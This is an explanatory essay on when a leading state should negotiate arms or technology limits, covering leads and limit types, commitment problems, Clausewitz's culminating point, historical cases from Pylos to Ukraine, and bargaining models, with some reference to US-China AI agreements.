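# Negotiating Arms and Technology Limits While Ahead: When a Leading State Should Open Talks

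## What it means to negotiate limits while ahead

Rival states sometimes agree to limit the weapons or strategic technologies in which they compete, either when they are roughly level or while one is still clearly ahead. The leading state can offer limits at the height of its advantage, build further and talk later, or refuse limits altogether. Governments have faced this choice over fleets, atomic bombs and missiles, and the United States now faces it over artificial intelligence, the subject of its talks with China in 2026. The choice is hard because advantages fade. The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz wrote of a culminating point, past which pressing on weakens the side that holds the advantage, and a state that wants to bargain from its best position has to guess where that point lies.

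### Leader, follower and lead

The leader is the state or bloc of states that is ahead in the capability under discussion. The follower is the rival that is behind and may be catching up. These roles apply to one capability at a time, so a state can be the leader in submarines and the follower in missile defence.

A state's lead is how far ahead it is, which can mean at least three things. The simplest is having more of something. If one side has 100 warheads and the other has 40, the lead is 60 warheads.

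A lead can also be measured in time, by how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The same gap of 60 warheads is a one-year lead if the leader took a year to build them, and a ten-year lead if it took ten. People usually describe leads in AI this way because there is no agreed unit of capability. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, for example, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and argues that what each side wants from an agreement may be sensitive to that figure.

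Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped today, and it can be much longer than the lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a mathematical model of an AI pause between two countries, models a follower that is six months behind but needs twelve months to catch a leader that has halted. Catching up takes longer in the model because the follower learns much of what it knows from the leader and has less left to learn as it gets closer. Both figures are illustrative, since they come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than from measurements of real countries.

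Finally, a lead can be an advantage that the leader is able to use. A state may have more weapons, and have had them earlier, and still gain nothing from the difference. In one scenario in Gan's model, both countries agree to pause for 36 months, the follower cheats from the first day, and the leader waits out the full term anyway. The follower overtakes the leader's frozen position, but once the leader restarts, it still reaches the endpoint first, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster. The cheating does harm only if the follower can use its temporary lead in the meantime.

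A state can use a military lead by threatening force without firing a shot. Thomas Schelling, the economist whose work shaped American nuclear strategy, held that in the nuclear age "military power is not so much exercised as threatened". Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, points out that this view is hard to reconcile with Schelling's other main cause, the stability that comes from both sides being vulnerable. In July 1961 Schelling was advising President Kennedy on how the United States might use nuclear weapons to bargain over Berlin, within months of publishing a book on how the superpowers could cooperate. The more a leading state expects to gain from threats based on its lead, the more it gives up by agreeing to limits.

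### Arms control as cooperation between potential enemies

That book was *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which Schelling wrote with Morton Halperin. They defined arms control by its recognition that potential enemies have a common interest and that "cooperation even between potential enemies with respect to their military establishments" is possible. Both sides want to avoid a war that neither wants, hold down the costs and risks of the competition, and limit the violence if war comes. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), calls theirs the most widely used definition. It does not require fewer weapons. *The Future of Arms Control*, also published in 1961, makes the same point.

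The idea that a government can pursue arms limits as part of its defence policy now sounds obvious. Jervis explains in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that it did not in the late 1950s, because most Americans thought of disarmament and military policy as separate subjects, if not opposite ones. Even hardened cold warriors would grant that the United States and the Soviet Union had some interests in common. Schelling and Halperin reached the idea by arguing that these interests extended to military policy itself, where everyone had assumed the conflict was sharpest.

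The classic theory has a gap on the question of timing, though, because it treats the two sides as interchangeable, with no leader or follower, as Jervis also notices. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) fills part of this gap by distinguishing agreements that aim at disarmament, at stability and at advantage. A state seeking advantage can try to bind its rival more tightly than itself, or it can propose terms that look symmetrical but restrict the technology in which the rival is stronger. Between the world wars, the United States and Britain imposed a ten-to-six ratio in naval strength on Japan, and Maurer counts relative advantage among the main influences on that bargain.

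He does not dismiss this as cynicism. If aggressive states cause wars, keeping peaceful states stronger may prevent them, although every state is likely to consider itself peaceful. In practice governments have mixed their purposes, and Maurer's main case, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, served all three over its lifetime. A follower therefore has good reason to ask which purpose a leader's offer is meant to serve.

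### Kinds of limit and what they do to the gap

What it means to negotiate limits while ahead depends largely on the form of the limit. For example, a leader might have 100 units of some weapon and a follower 40. Without an agreement, the leader would add 10 units a year and the follower 20, since copying is often quicker than inventing. The table shows where each side would stand after two years under several kinds of agreement, if both sides comply and build as much as the terms allow.

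| Limit | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 120 | 80 | 40, and closing |
| Freeze at present levels | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Equal ceiling of 100 | 100 | 80 | 20, and closing |
| Ratio of 10 to 6, leader held at 100 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Ban on testing | 120 | 80 | 40 in numbers; the gap in tested designs stays |
| Ban on deployment | 120 in store | 80 in store | 40 in store, none in the field |
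| Agreed slowdown to half speed | 110 | 60 | 50, and closing |

A freeze keeps both sides at their current levels and preserves the gap, so the leader likes it most and the follower likes it least. An equal ceiling allows both sides the same level, so the leader gives up its lead. In the example, a ceiling of 100 leaves the leader worse off than no agreement would, because it stops only the leader, which is already at 100. The follower catches up in three years instead of the six it would need in an unlimited race. A lower ceiling, such as 40, would require the leader to scrap 60 units and lose its whole lead at once.

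A ratio lies between these. It fixes the proportion between the two sides, so the gap depends on how much they hold. At ten to six, a leader with 100 units is ahead by 40, but if both sides later cut by half, the gap shrinks to 20.

Some agreements restrict testing or deployment instead of the number of weapons. A test ban lets both sides keep building what they already know how to build, but stops them from proving new designs. It favors whichever side has finished its tests, which will usually be the leader. A deployment ban removes the advantage a state can use today, but lets it keep its stocks and know-how. If the agreement collapsed, the leader could probably field more weapons, sooner, than the other side.

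In a slowdown, both sides continue at a lower speed. If both halve their speed, the follower in the example needs twelve years to catch up, but it would need only four if the leader alone halved its speed.

Real limits do not always fall into one row. Finke considers a cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model. The cap is an equal ceiling on computing power, but its effect on AI is closer to a slowdown, since better data and algorithms would continue to improve the models under it. A leader gives up a great deal under such a cap if it is ahead because it has more chips, but rather little if it is ahead because its researchers know more.

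A freeze can also weaken the leader's position in a way that the capability gap doesn't show. In Gan's model, both countries stop advancing their AI but keep accumulating computing power, so the longer the freeze lasts, the faster a follower that decided to cheat could advance. The capability gap stays the same, but the time the follower would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two.

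### Why an agreement that suits both sides can fail

Each side will sign only terms it prefers to no agreement, and the terms both would sign make up the bargaining range. In the example, suppose the leader would stay at 100 units if the follower promised to stay at or below 75, and the follower would accept any limit of at least 55. The range then includes every follower limit from 55 to 75. A ratio of ten to six falls within it, since the follower's limit would be 60. The follower would reject the freeze, and the leader would reject an equal ceiling of 100.

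There is reason to expect that such a range usually exists. Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that because every side loses something by fighting, rational states should nearly always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to war. His reasoning also applies to arms races to the extent that racing leaves both sides poorer or less safe. He then asks why states so often fail to reach such a settlement, and two of his answers apply directly to leaders and followers.

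One is the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because a party would later have an "incentive to renege on the terms". Suppose the follower accepts a limit of 60 units while it is weak. Ten years later it has a larger economy and better engineers, and would gain by building more than 60. The leader can foresee this at the signing and may decide that the follower's promise is worth little. The follower has a similar worry, since a leader with a stronger industry could break the agreement and extend its lead, and no court can hold either state to its word.

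The other answer is private information. Each government knows things about its own strength that its rival does not, and each may gain by misleading the other. A leader might exaggerate its lead to get better terms, or play it down to avoid frightening the follower into a crash programme. In a contest over technology, much of this private information is hidden progress, meaning advances that the other side cannot see. A breakout occurs when a state uses such advances to jump past an agreed limit. The response window is the time its rival has to discover the breakout and respond before it becomes decisive.

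Diffusion complicates negotiating limits while ahead. It is the spread of a leader's technology or know-how to others through publication, copying, theft, trade or example (knowing that something is possible is often a large part of learning to do it). A limit on what the follower may build does not stop it from learning, so its capabilities outside the agreement can grow while its declared stock stays the same.

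Verification is how each side checks that the other is keeping its word. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which Washington and Beijing would both like to stop a dangerous line of AI development, but each fears that the other will race on, so a promise without a check is not enough for either. Detecting violations is only part of verification. Gan cites a 1989 US government assessment for the START negotiations on strategic nuclear arms, which separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether a given violation matters, and having a countermeasure ready in time.

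*Working with the Adversary*, a study by the American defence research organisation CNA, examined three Cold War attempts at nuclear cooperation, including the test moratorium of 1958–61. It concluded that cooperation is more likely to last when cheating is hard to conceal, when leaders take a long view, and when neither side thinks relative gains matter. Three cases are a small sample, but the last condition is awkward for a leading state because its lead is a relative gain.

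### The three choices

The case for a leading state opening talks when its lead is largest is that it then has the most to offer, and the follower has the most to gain from restraining it. If the gap is going to close anyway, an agreement may secure terms that preserve some of the leader's advantage afterward. If the leader waits, the follower will need an agreement less each year as it catches up.

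Those who would build first and negotiate later argue that the lead may still be growing, and that a follower that sees itself falling further behind will settle for less. They add that waiting would give the leader time to develop ways to verify an agreement, and that a longer lead would leave it more room for error if the other side cheats. In the debate over superintelligence, AI that would far surpass human abilities, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists racing ahead while slowing opponents among the alternatives to its own proposal for a halt.

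The case for refusing talks rests on a judgement about the rival. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that America's adversaries want to overturn the order that Washington hopes to stabilise, and that such opposed aims make meaningful arms control impossible (NIPP, 2025). If that is right, limits restrain only the side that honours them, and the leader is safer keeping its superiority for as long as it can.

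## When an advantage peaks, and why leaders wait past it

A state can negotiate at the peak of its advantage only if the advantage does peak and somebody notices in time. The idea that advantages peak comes from land warfare. In *On War* (1832), Clausewitz asked why armies that keep winning so often end up weaker than they started. His answer applies to diplomacy because he saw conquest partly as preparation for peace talks. The attacker, he wrote, gains advantages to use later in negotiating a peace, but loses troops immediately in gaining them.

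### How an advance uses up an army

Winning a battle makes an army stronger at first. The enemy has usually lost more men, along with stores and bridges. As the army advances, the enemy also loses provinces that would have sent it recruits. Its allies may desert it, and its soldiers may lose heart.

The advance also weakens the attacker, and the effect grows with distance. The army has to garrison captured towns and surround or watch the fortresses it passes. Clausewitz estimated that a fortress near the supply line ties down at least twice as many men as it contains. The supply line runs further through hostile country, where even a small raid can do damage. Reinforcements take longer to arrive, while the enemy retreats towards its own. Other states may become alarmed and help the enemy.

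An advance also tends to weaken the invader before it brings any benefit. In his view, captured provinces hardly matter until the invader has taken a quarter or a third of the country, but every siege and garrison takes men away immediately. He concluded that an advance usually reduces the superiority that made it possible.

Stopping after the first victory can be too early. Suppose an invader starts with 100,000 men, needs 70,000 to hold whatever it takes, and loses 10,000 taking each province. After three provinces, it has 70,000 men left and three provinces to trade. If it takes a fourth, it has 60,000 men, too few to hold any of them. The army was largest at the start, but its bargaining position was best after the third province, which was the culminating point. Clausewitz held that superiority is a means to an end, so a commander who stops with plenty to spare has wasted some of it.

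Going too far is much worse than stopping short, because the counterblow is usually stronger than the original attack. Clausewitz also believed defence to be the stronger form of war, but he argued that an exhausted attacker who halts and digs in deep in foreign territory has few of the defender's advantages. The army can still use the ground, but it has no prepared positions, the local people are against it, and an enemy whose land it occupies is much less likely to remain passive.

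Commanders miss the peak of their advantage partly because of momentum. Clausewitz compared an attacking army to a horse pulling a load uphill, which "finds it less difficult to advance than to stop". Commanders also have to guess whether the enemy will collapse after the first blow or fight back more fiercely, and whether neutral states will stay out. They can find out for certain only by going on. Clausewitz thought that most generals respond by stopping too soon, while the bold ones go too far.

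### Athens refuses an offer

Athens gained a lucky advantage over Sparta in 425 BC, the seventh year of their war. Athenian troops had fortified Pylos, a headland on the coast of the Peloponnese, and Sparta had landed 420 heavy infantry on the island opposite. The Athenian fleet then beat the Spartan ships in the harbour and cut off the island. According to Thucydides's *History of the Peloponnesian War*, Spartan officials came to see for themselves, decided they could not save the men, and asked for an armistice. They handed over about sixty ships as security and sent envoys to Athens.

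The envoys offered peace and an alliance in return for the men. Much of their speech was about timing. They argued that Sparta had been the greatest power in Greece and that a single error of judgement had left it asking for peace. The same could happen to Athens, so sensible people make peace while their luck holds. They added that a settlement lasts longest when the winner asks for less than it could get, because harsh terms make an enemy want revenge, while an enemy that gets better terms than it expected "owes a debt of generosity" and honour inclines it to keep its word.

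The envoys' argument concerns the commitment problem. They admitted that Sparta would one day be strong enough to break its promise, but argued that the terms would affect whether it wanted to. They offered little else to hold Sparta to the bargain once it had its soldiers back.

Athens turned the Spartan envoys down. The Athenians assumed they could have the treaty whenever they liked and, as Thucydides put it, "grasped at something further". Cleon, a popular politician, persuaded them to demand that the men on the island surrender and that Sparta restore Nisaea, Pegae, Troezen and Achaia, which Athens had given up in an earlier settlement. The envoys asked to discuss these demands with a small committee, because if they offered concessions in front of a crowd and the talks failed, they would lose credit with Sparta's allies. Cleon called this proof of bad faith, and the envoys went home.

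Pylos is a less tidy lesson than it first appears, because Athens was in a stronger position a few months after refusing Sparta's offer than when it refused. At first the blockade went badly. Helots, the serfs of Sparta, smuggled in food by night in return for their freedom, winter was coming, and the Athenians began to regret refusing. Then Cleon, goaded into taking command, promised to finish the job in twenty days and did so. He brought back 292 prisoners, about 120 of them full Spartans. The other Greeks had thought Spartans would never surrender. Athens announced that it would kill the prisoners if Sparta invaded its territory again. Raiders from Pylos stirred up the helots, and Sparta sent one embassy after another to Athens.

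Athens may have made a mistake afterwards, when it kept asking for more and sent each embassy away. It then lost battles at Delium and at Amphipolis, a northern city that had already gone over to Sparta, and began to fear that its own allies would revolt. Thucydides reports that by then the Athenians regretted letting the chance at Pylos go. Cleon and Brasidas, the Spartan general who had most opposed peace, both died at Amphipolis.

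Athens and Sparta made the Peace of Nicias in 421 BC, each agreeing to return its conquests, with some exceptions. Of the four places Cleon had demanded, Athens kept only Nisaea, which it had captured in the meantime, and it agreed to give back Pylos and the prisoners. In return Sparta promised to hand over Amphipolis, but its commander there refused. Athens released the prisoners but kept Pylos. Sparta's allies in Boeotia, Corinth, Elis and Megara voted against the treaty. Athens and Sparta had sworn to keep the peace for fifty years. They stayed out of each other's territory for less than seven, and damaged each other elsewhere throughout that time.

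Athens therefore got less in 421 than it had asked for in 425. It is less clear that it got less than the envoys had offered, since they offered mostly friendship. It is also unclear whether Sparta could have delivered even that, because the allies who rejected the treaty in 421 might well have rejected one four years earlier. The treaty of 421 was not a fair test of the envoys' theory that moderate terms last longest, because by then both sides were settling out of exhaustion.

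Thucydides is also the main source, and he was not neutral. He had commanded Athenian forces near Amphipolis and spent twenty years in exile afterwards. He called Cleon's promise crazy, though he recorded that Cleon kept it. He also said he wrote speeches partly according to what he thought the occasion called for, so the arguments about fortune and generosity may be as much his as the Spartans'.

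### Japan asks for talks

In 1905 Japan came much closer to stopping in time. It had gone to war with Russia the year before over Korea and Manchuria, and in March it won the battle of Mukden, the largest of the war, in which about 70,000 of its soldiers were killed or wounded. The Russian army retreated but survived, and the Trans-Siberian Railway was bringing it fresh troops, while Japan had few left to send. Yamagata Aritomo, the chief of the general staff, warned the government that Russia still had powerful forces at home while Japan had exhausted its own. Japan was also running short of trained officers and paying for much of the war with loans raised in London and New York.

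These are the symptoms Clausewitz described, and the Japanese high command recognised them. Kodama Gentarō, the chief of staff in Manchuria, travelled to Tokyo to urge the government to make peace. But Russia would not talk yet, because its Baltic fleet was still on the way to the Pacific. The Japanese navy destroyed that fleet at Tsushima at the end of May. Within days the Japanese government asked President Theodore Roosevelt to invite both sides to a conference and to present the invitation as his own idea.

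The request for secrecy mattered because Japan's bargaining position depended on Russia believing that Japan could fight on, and a government that asks for peace may reveal that it cannot. Private information was a problem for the follower as well as the leader, since the Russians knew they had lost every major battle but could not see Japan's reserves.

At Portsmouth, in New Hampshire, Japan asked for an indemnity and for the whole island of Sakhalin, which its troops had occupied in July after both sides had agreed to talk. Sergei Witte, the Russian negotiator, refused to pay anything. The Japanese government had decided that it would give up both demands sooner than continue the war, but Russia agreed to part with half of the island. Under the treaty of 5 September:

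- Russia recognised Japan's predominant interests in Korea.
- Russia transferred to Japan its lease on Port Arthur and the surrounding peninsula, and the railway running north from there to Changchun.
- Japan received the southern half of Sakhalin, and fishing rights along Russia's Pacific coast.
- Both armies were to leave Manchuria, apart from guards on the railways.
- Russia paid no indemnity.

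Japan had gained what it went to war for. But many Japanese had heard about eighteen months of victories and nothing about the missing reserves, so they had expected Russia to pay an indemnity. On the day of the signing, a crowd protested in Tokyo's Hibiya Park. Rioters burned police posts across the city, seventeen people died, and the government declared martial law. The government could hardly have prepared the public for modest terms, because any explanation it gave in Tokyo would also have reached the Russians. A state that stops at the right moment may therefore seem to its own people to have given up a victory.

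Several things made the decision easier for Japan than it had been for Athens. Japan's aims were limited, and it had thought from the beginning about how to end the war, when it sent Kaneko Kentarō to the United States to cultivate Roosevelt. Russia also had reasons to settle, with revolution spreading at home. Most importantly, Japan could tell that it was near its peak by measuring the state of its own army and treasury, whereas Athens would have had to foresee two defeats in battle.

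### Why governments postpone

Success tends to raise the winner's demands. In the spring of 425 BC Athens had no plan to recover Troezen, but by the summer it would not make peace without getting the city back. Clausewitz noticed the same habit in generals, who seldom decide in advance how much to conquer and let events carry them further than they intended.

A leader that raises its demands can prevent a deal even when the follower is ready to concede more. In the earlier example, any limit on the follower between 55 and 75 units suited both sides. Suppose the follower suffers a setback and would now accept a limit of 50. If the leader responds to the same news by insisting on no more than 45, no limit suits both sides.

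A winning side may also think it has no need to hurry. Waiting has real value because offers sometimes stay open and later ones are sometimes better, and formal models of bargaining can calculate that value. Athens acted as if the Spartan offer would stay open, but its position rested on the prisoners and on Spartan fear, and neither was permanent. The winner also tends to notice the other side's weakness more than its own rising costs, because it has been trying to cause that weakness.

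The most respectable reason for delay is that the state is not yet strong enough. Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, made the classic case for this in February 1950, arguing that the only way to deal with the Soviet Union was to create "situations of strength". He was speaking a few months after the first Soviet atomic test and the communist victory in China. Acheson doubted that Moscow would honour any agreement that did not reflect the actual balance of power, so he wanted to strengthen the West's position before negotiating. By strength he meant much more than weapons. It included the recovery of Western Europe and a working alliance, which would leave fewer weak places for the Soviet Union to exploit and would be worth having whether or not talks followed.

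Winston Churchill had drawn the opposite conclusion in 1948, when he called for a settlement before the Soviet Union had the bomb. Acheson's approach became the policy, and Coral Bell, an Australian scholar of international relations, examined the results in *Negotiation from Strength* (1962). She argued that the promised negotiation kept moving further into the future. Western governments said rearmament would lead to talks, but they did not decide how much strength they needed or what they would ask for once they had it.

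Leaders wait partly because a government that feels weak fears negotiating on bad terms, but once it feels strong, it sees less reason to concede anything. Unless it decides beforehand how much strength is enough, no point in its buildup will seem like the right time to open talks. The rival is also building, so a state can become much stronger without getting further ahead. American defence spending more than tripled between 1950 and 1953, and the United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952, but the Soviet Union tested its own thermonuclear bomb nine months later.

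Despite Bell's criticism, Acheson may have been reasonable to wait in 1950. American rearmament had hardly started, and parts of the Western position probably did improve over the next few years. Waiting with no agreed test for when to stop is harder to defend. Acheson could have answered that there was nothing to agree on with Stalin at any level of strength. That may be true, but it would mean that the whole policy was to build strength and that talk of negotiation only served to justify it to the public.

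### General Milley's advice on Ukraine

In November 2022, American officials had a similar disagreement over whether to press Ukraine to negotiate an end to its war with Russia. Ukraine had just driven Russian troops out of much of the Kharkiv region, and Russia was retreating from the city of Kherson. Satellite images showed the Russians digging trenches. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued in internal meetings that Ukraine had achieved about as much as it could expect before winter and should now try to secure its gains by negotiation (Baker, 2022, *Top U.S. General Urges Diplomacy in Ukraine While Biden Advisers Resist*, New York Times).

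General Mark Milley made two different arguments for negotiating in public. At the Economic Club of New York on 9 November 2022, he argued from stalemate, saying that an early refusal to negotiate in the First World War had led to millions more casualties (Economic Club of New York, *Gen. Mark A. Milley, Chair of the Joint Chiefs of Staff*). A week later he argued from Ukrainian strength, telling reporters that the time to negotiate is "when you're at your strength and your opponent is at weakness" (CNN, *Pentagon Holds Press Briefing On War In Ukraine*, 2022). He put the chance of expelling the Russians soon as "not high", because Russia still held about 20 per cent of Ukraine and the areas Ukraine had recovered were small by comparison. Both arguments fit a culminating point, where an advance has gone about as far as it can.

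President Biden and Jake Sullivan, his national security adviser, disagreed. Officials told Baker that a pause would only give Vladimir Putin time to regroup for another attack, and that pressing for talks would encourage him to drag out the war until Washington put pressure on Ukraine for him. Daniel Fried, a former American diplomat, disputed the forecast itself and thought further Ukrainian victories were possible, even likely. Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, said at the briefing that Ukraine would decide when to negotiate, and Milley had said much the same. The National Interest's *Milley Doubles Down on Support for Ukraine Negotiations* reported that Ukraine's commander, Valeriy Zaluzhny, told Milley that Russia would have to leave all occupied territory first.

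Milley's forecast has held up better than Fried's. Ukraine's main offensive in 2023 failed to break through the Russian lines in the south. Milley's advice might still have failed, since Putin had shown no willingness to negotiate, and correctly guessing when an advantage will peak does not make the other side's promises reliable. Raising the subject also made Ukrainians worry that Washington was about to abandon them, and White House officials hurried to reassure them, according to the Economic Club of New York's *Wars, Pandemic, Insurrection, U.F.O.s*. The Spartan envoys had feared something similar when they asked to speak in private.

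### Whether a lead in technology peaks at all

Anyone who knows that a state later declined can easily pick out when its advantage peaked and call the failure to negotiate then a mistake. For Athens, that moment could be the envoys' visit, the capture of the island, or the months before Delium. But an Athenian who judged the refusal to negotiate just after Cleon's return would have called it a success.

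In some wars, pressing on was right. Clausewitz accepted that an attacker may defeat its enemy before its own superiority runs out, in which case stopping early would be a mistake. He thought Napoleon had made such campaigns possible, though most wars would still end short of total victory. The culminating point therefore works better as a list of things to check than as a rule for predicting when to stop: whether reserves are shrinking, whether each gain takes more effort than the last, and whether other states are joining the opposition. A state can check these without knowing the future, as Japan could in 1905.

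Some items on the list do not apply to technology. A laboratory does not need garrisons to hold the discoveries it has already made, and its supply line does not lengthen as it advances. Earlier progress can even make later progress easier, as it does for the leader in Gan's model of an AI pause. A state that spends too much on a technology may have to slow down, but it usually keeps what it knows, whereas an army that advances too far can lose everything it has taken.

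Other items also apply well here. A leader's success may frighten its rival into a larger effort and drive other states to help that rival, and the leader may relax. Its lead can also shrink simply because the follower is moving faster. In the earlier example of 100 units against 40, the follower builds twice as fast, so the gap is widest on the first day. The leader still has more units every year, so it isn't exhausting itself, and the gap would close sooner if it stopped building.

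A lead does not peak while the leader keeps advancing faster than the follower. If the leader added 30 units a year and the follower 20, the gap would grow from 60 to 80 in two years. A government that opened talks on the first day because it believed all advantages fade would have been wrong about its own. A lead that has begun to shrink can also recover if the leader makes a new discovery. For a leader in technology, whether the gap is growing or shrinking is a better guide to when to open talks than its current size, but the leader can judge this only as well as it knows its rival's progress.

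## What a temporary lead is worth in a bargain

Suppose a leading state knows roughly when its lead will end. It could negotiate now, or keep racing and negotiate after the follower has caught up. If both sides keep their promises and agree about how long the lead will last, the choice matters less than most people would expect. The case for or against early talks therefore depends mostly on what happens when a side breaks its promises or the two sides disagree about how long the lead will last.

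### The terms that a three-year lead can buy

The value of a deal depends on what each side would get without one. Fearon illustrates this with two states dividing $100. If they fail to agree, they can fight for the whole sum, with an even chance of winning and a cost of $20 each. Fighting is then worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each side more than $30.

An arms race works in much the same way, except that the strength of the two sides changes over time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states compete for a prize that renews every year, such as the money, security and influence that come from a technology. If both race, the leader gets 80% of the prize for three years. Then the follower catches up, and each gets 50% from then on. Racing costs each side 5% of the prize a year. Both sides count each year's prize as worth 0.9 times the previous year's.

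With these weights, the first three years account for about 27% of the future's total value, and the years after catch-up for the other 73%. The leader's average share from racing is therefore 0.27 × 80 + 0.73 × 50, or about 58%. Subtracting the cost of the race leaves 53%, the least it will accept in a permanent deal. The follower averages 42%, or 37% after its own costs, so it would rather race than give the leader more than 63%. The bargaining range for the leader's share is therefore 53% to 63%.

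A leader that insists on keeping 80% in a permanent deal is asking the follower for permanent concessions based on a lead that would last only three more years. Its government may still find 58% insulting because it has 80% today. The same calculation gives the range for leads of other lengths.

| Years until the follower catches up | Leader's average share from racing | Least the leader would accept | Most the follower would concede |
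|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 55% |
| 1 | 53% | 48% | 58% |
| 3 | 58% | 53% | 63% |
| 10 | 70% | 65% | 75% |

### Why waiting can cost so little

If the leader waits three years, the range will have fallen to 45–55%. Suppose the two sides always settle at the midpoint of the range. A deal now would give the leader 58% permanently, and a deal at parity would give it 50%, so the leader seems to lose 8 points by waiting.

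But the leader also collects 80% of the prize in each year that it waits, so its share over the whole future still averages 58%. It loses only what it spends on racing in the meantime, which is 5 points a year for three years. Those three years make up 27% of the total value, so the loss averages about 1.4 points over the whole future. The follower loses the same amount.

A leader can give up its lead in a deal or use it until it runs out, and in this example it gets nearly the same either way. As advocates of early talks point out, the follower needs an agreement less each year, but it would have taken this into account in any deal it signed at the start.

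The result would be different if racing cost more. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried about the cost of staying ahead. Eisenhower told his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the United States could deter the Soviet Union by keeping a superior ability to strike, but that paying for it indefinitely might "drive us to war" or into dictatorship. He wondered whether it would be a duty to start the war at the best available moment. Powell uses the letter to show that a state may prefer fighting to peace if deterring its rival forever costs more than trying to remove the threat.

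### Promises that neither side can rely on

The sum of 1.4 points depends on a deal signed today still holding after the follower catches up. Suppose the deal gives the leader 58% and puts no limit on what the follower may build. Three years later the two are level. The follower is getting 42% under the deal and could get 45% by racing, so it can credibly threaten to leave, and they renegotiate to 50%.

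The leader can foresee this. If it gets 58% for three years and 50% afterwards, it averages about 52%, less than the 53% it would get by racing forever. Racing for three years and then making a deal would give it nearly 57%. So it refuses to sign, although a deal that held would have left both sides better off.

Fearon argues that a declining state starts a preventive war because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it never expects the rival to attack. In 1914 the growth of Russian power alarmed German leaders, and Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans in return for being left alone. Fearon thinks such a promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing, because a stronger Russia would have pushed harder whatever its leaders had intended. Such a war can happen even if neither side is greedy or misunderstands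 the other.

A deal can avoid this problem by giving the leader 80% for three years and 50% afterwards. The terms then follow the balance of power, and neither side gains by reopening them.

Even that can fail if the leader can use its lead to settle the contest permanently. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of taking the whole prize forever if it attacks this year and a 50% chance if it attacks next year, and that fighting would destroy a tenth of the prize. Attacking now is worth 72% of the prize to the leader. The follower could offer the entire prize for this year, but from next year it could get 45% by fighting, so it would never leave the leader with more than 55%. If this year accounts for a tenth of the prize's total value, the follower's best offer is worth less than 60%, so the leader attacks.

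If the leader's chances fell from 80% to 50% over five years, by six points a year, the follower could make a good enough offer every year. Its best offer at the start would be worth just over 73%. Powell shows that, more generally, bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. A leader that expects to lose its advantage suddenly is therefore more dangerous, and harder to satisfy, than one that expects to lose it slowly.

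Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had people play a two-stage bargaining game in which the rising side made an offer and the declining side accepted it or fought. The rising side's odds of winning improved between the stages, and players fought fewer preventive wars when the improvement was smaller.

A leader can protect itself by insisting on a freeze, which stops the follower from reaching parity. But then the follower has to rely on the leader's promises. The leader has agreed to take 58% when it could have had 80% for the next few years, and once the follower has stopped advancing, the leader may want some of the difference back. The follower can respond only by racing again, which is worth 37% to it, so the leader could cut the follower's share from 42% to almost 37% before the follower would abandon the deal. The leader could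 take more if the follower's programme had run down during the freeze. If catching up would now take ten years instead of three, the leader would rather race than accept less than 65%.

A side that accepts an offer can also reveal how weak it is. *Fighting rather than Bargaining* (Fearon, 2007) models a civil war in which the government cannot commit to maintaining its offer. If the rebels accept, the government learns that they would have settled for less and lowers the offer, so the rebels may prefer to keep fighting. A follower that quickly accepts a leader's terms runs a similar risk.

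Both states therefore face a commitment problem. Without a freeze, the follower can reopen the terms once it reaches parity. A freeze prevents that, but the leader can later withdraw its concessions, so the follower will want those concessions before it freezes, while the leader will want the freeze first.

### Bargaining over power itself

In these models, the two sides bargain over the prize while their power changes on its own. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why the rising side doesn't offer to limit its future power. In his model, an offer divides both a territory and the resources that decide who would win a war over it. The game has two periods, and both sides know everything about each other. He proves that war never happens, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been. By giving up resources now, the rising state ensures it will have no reason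 to demand more later.

In the arms race example, the two sides would need to hold the follower at a level where the leader could expect about 58% of the prize from then on if the deal broke down. A freeze leaves the leader stronger than its share of the prize reflects, which tempts it to ask for more, while a deal with no limits lets the follower become too strong for its share. A ratio somewhere between a freeze and no limits can match each side's power to its share, which is a better argument for ratios than that they are a compromise.

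States have sometimes done this. After France's defeats in the eighteenth century, its minister Choiseul limited the rebuilt French navy to two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a British attack. In 1951 France and West Germany put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, which let Germany's economy grow while giving France early warning if Germany started to rearm. Chadefaux suspects that many more states have quietly held back without negotiating. That may well be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, because there is little evidence of why a war never came close to happening.

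The remedy fails when a state cannot give up the right amount of power. Training, morale and knowledge are difficult to hand over. Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems, because knowledge wins wars only when combined with material resources, and a state can compensate by giving up more of those. His answer is more convincing for armies than for a technology in which know-how makes up most of the lead. Other capabilities are all-or-nothing. A country either has a nuclear weapon or it doesn't, so giving up part of a nuclear programme may reassure nobody, and giving up all of it may leave the country dependent on its rival's promises.

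A follower that limits its forces to satisfy the leader becomes weaker against all its neighbours. Chadefaux shows, in a simplified model with three states, that fighting the leader may then be the better choice. Accepting limits can also be dangerous for politicians. An assassin shot Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi, in 1930 after he accepted the London naval treaty, which many on the Japanese right regarded as treason. Even if a government agrees to limits, a successor who values weapons for their own sake may abandon them.

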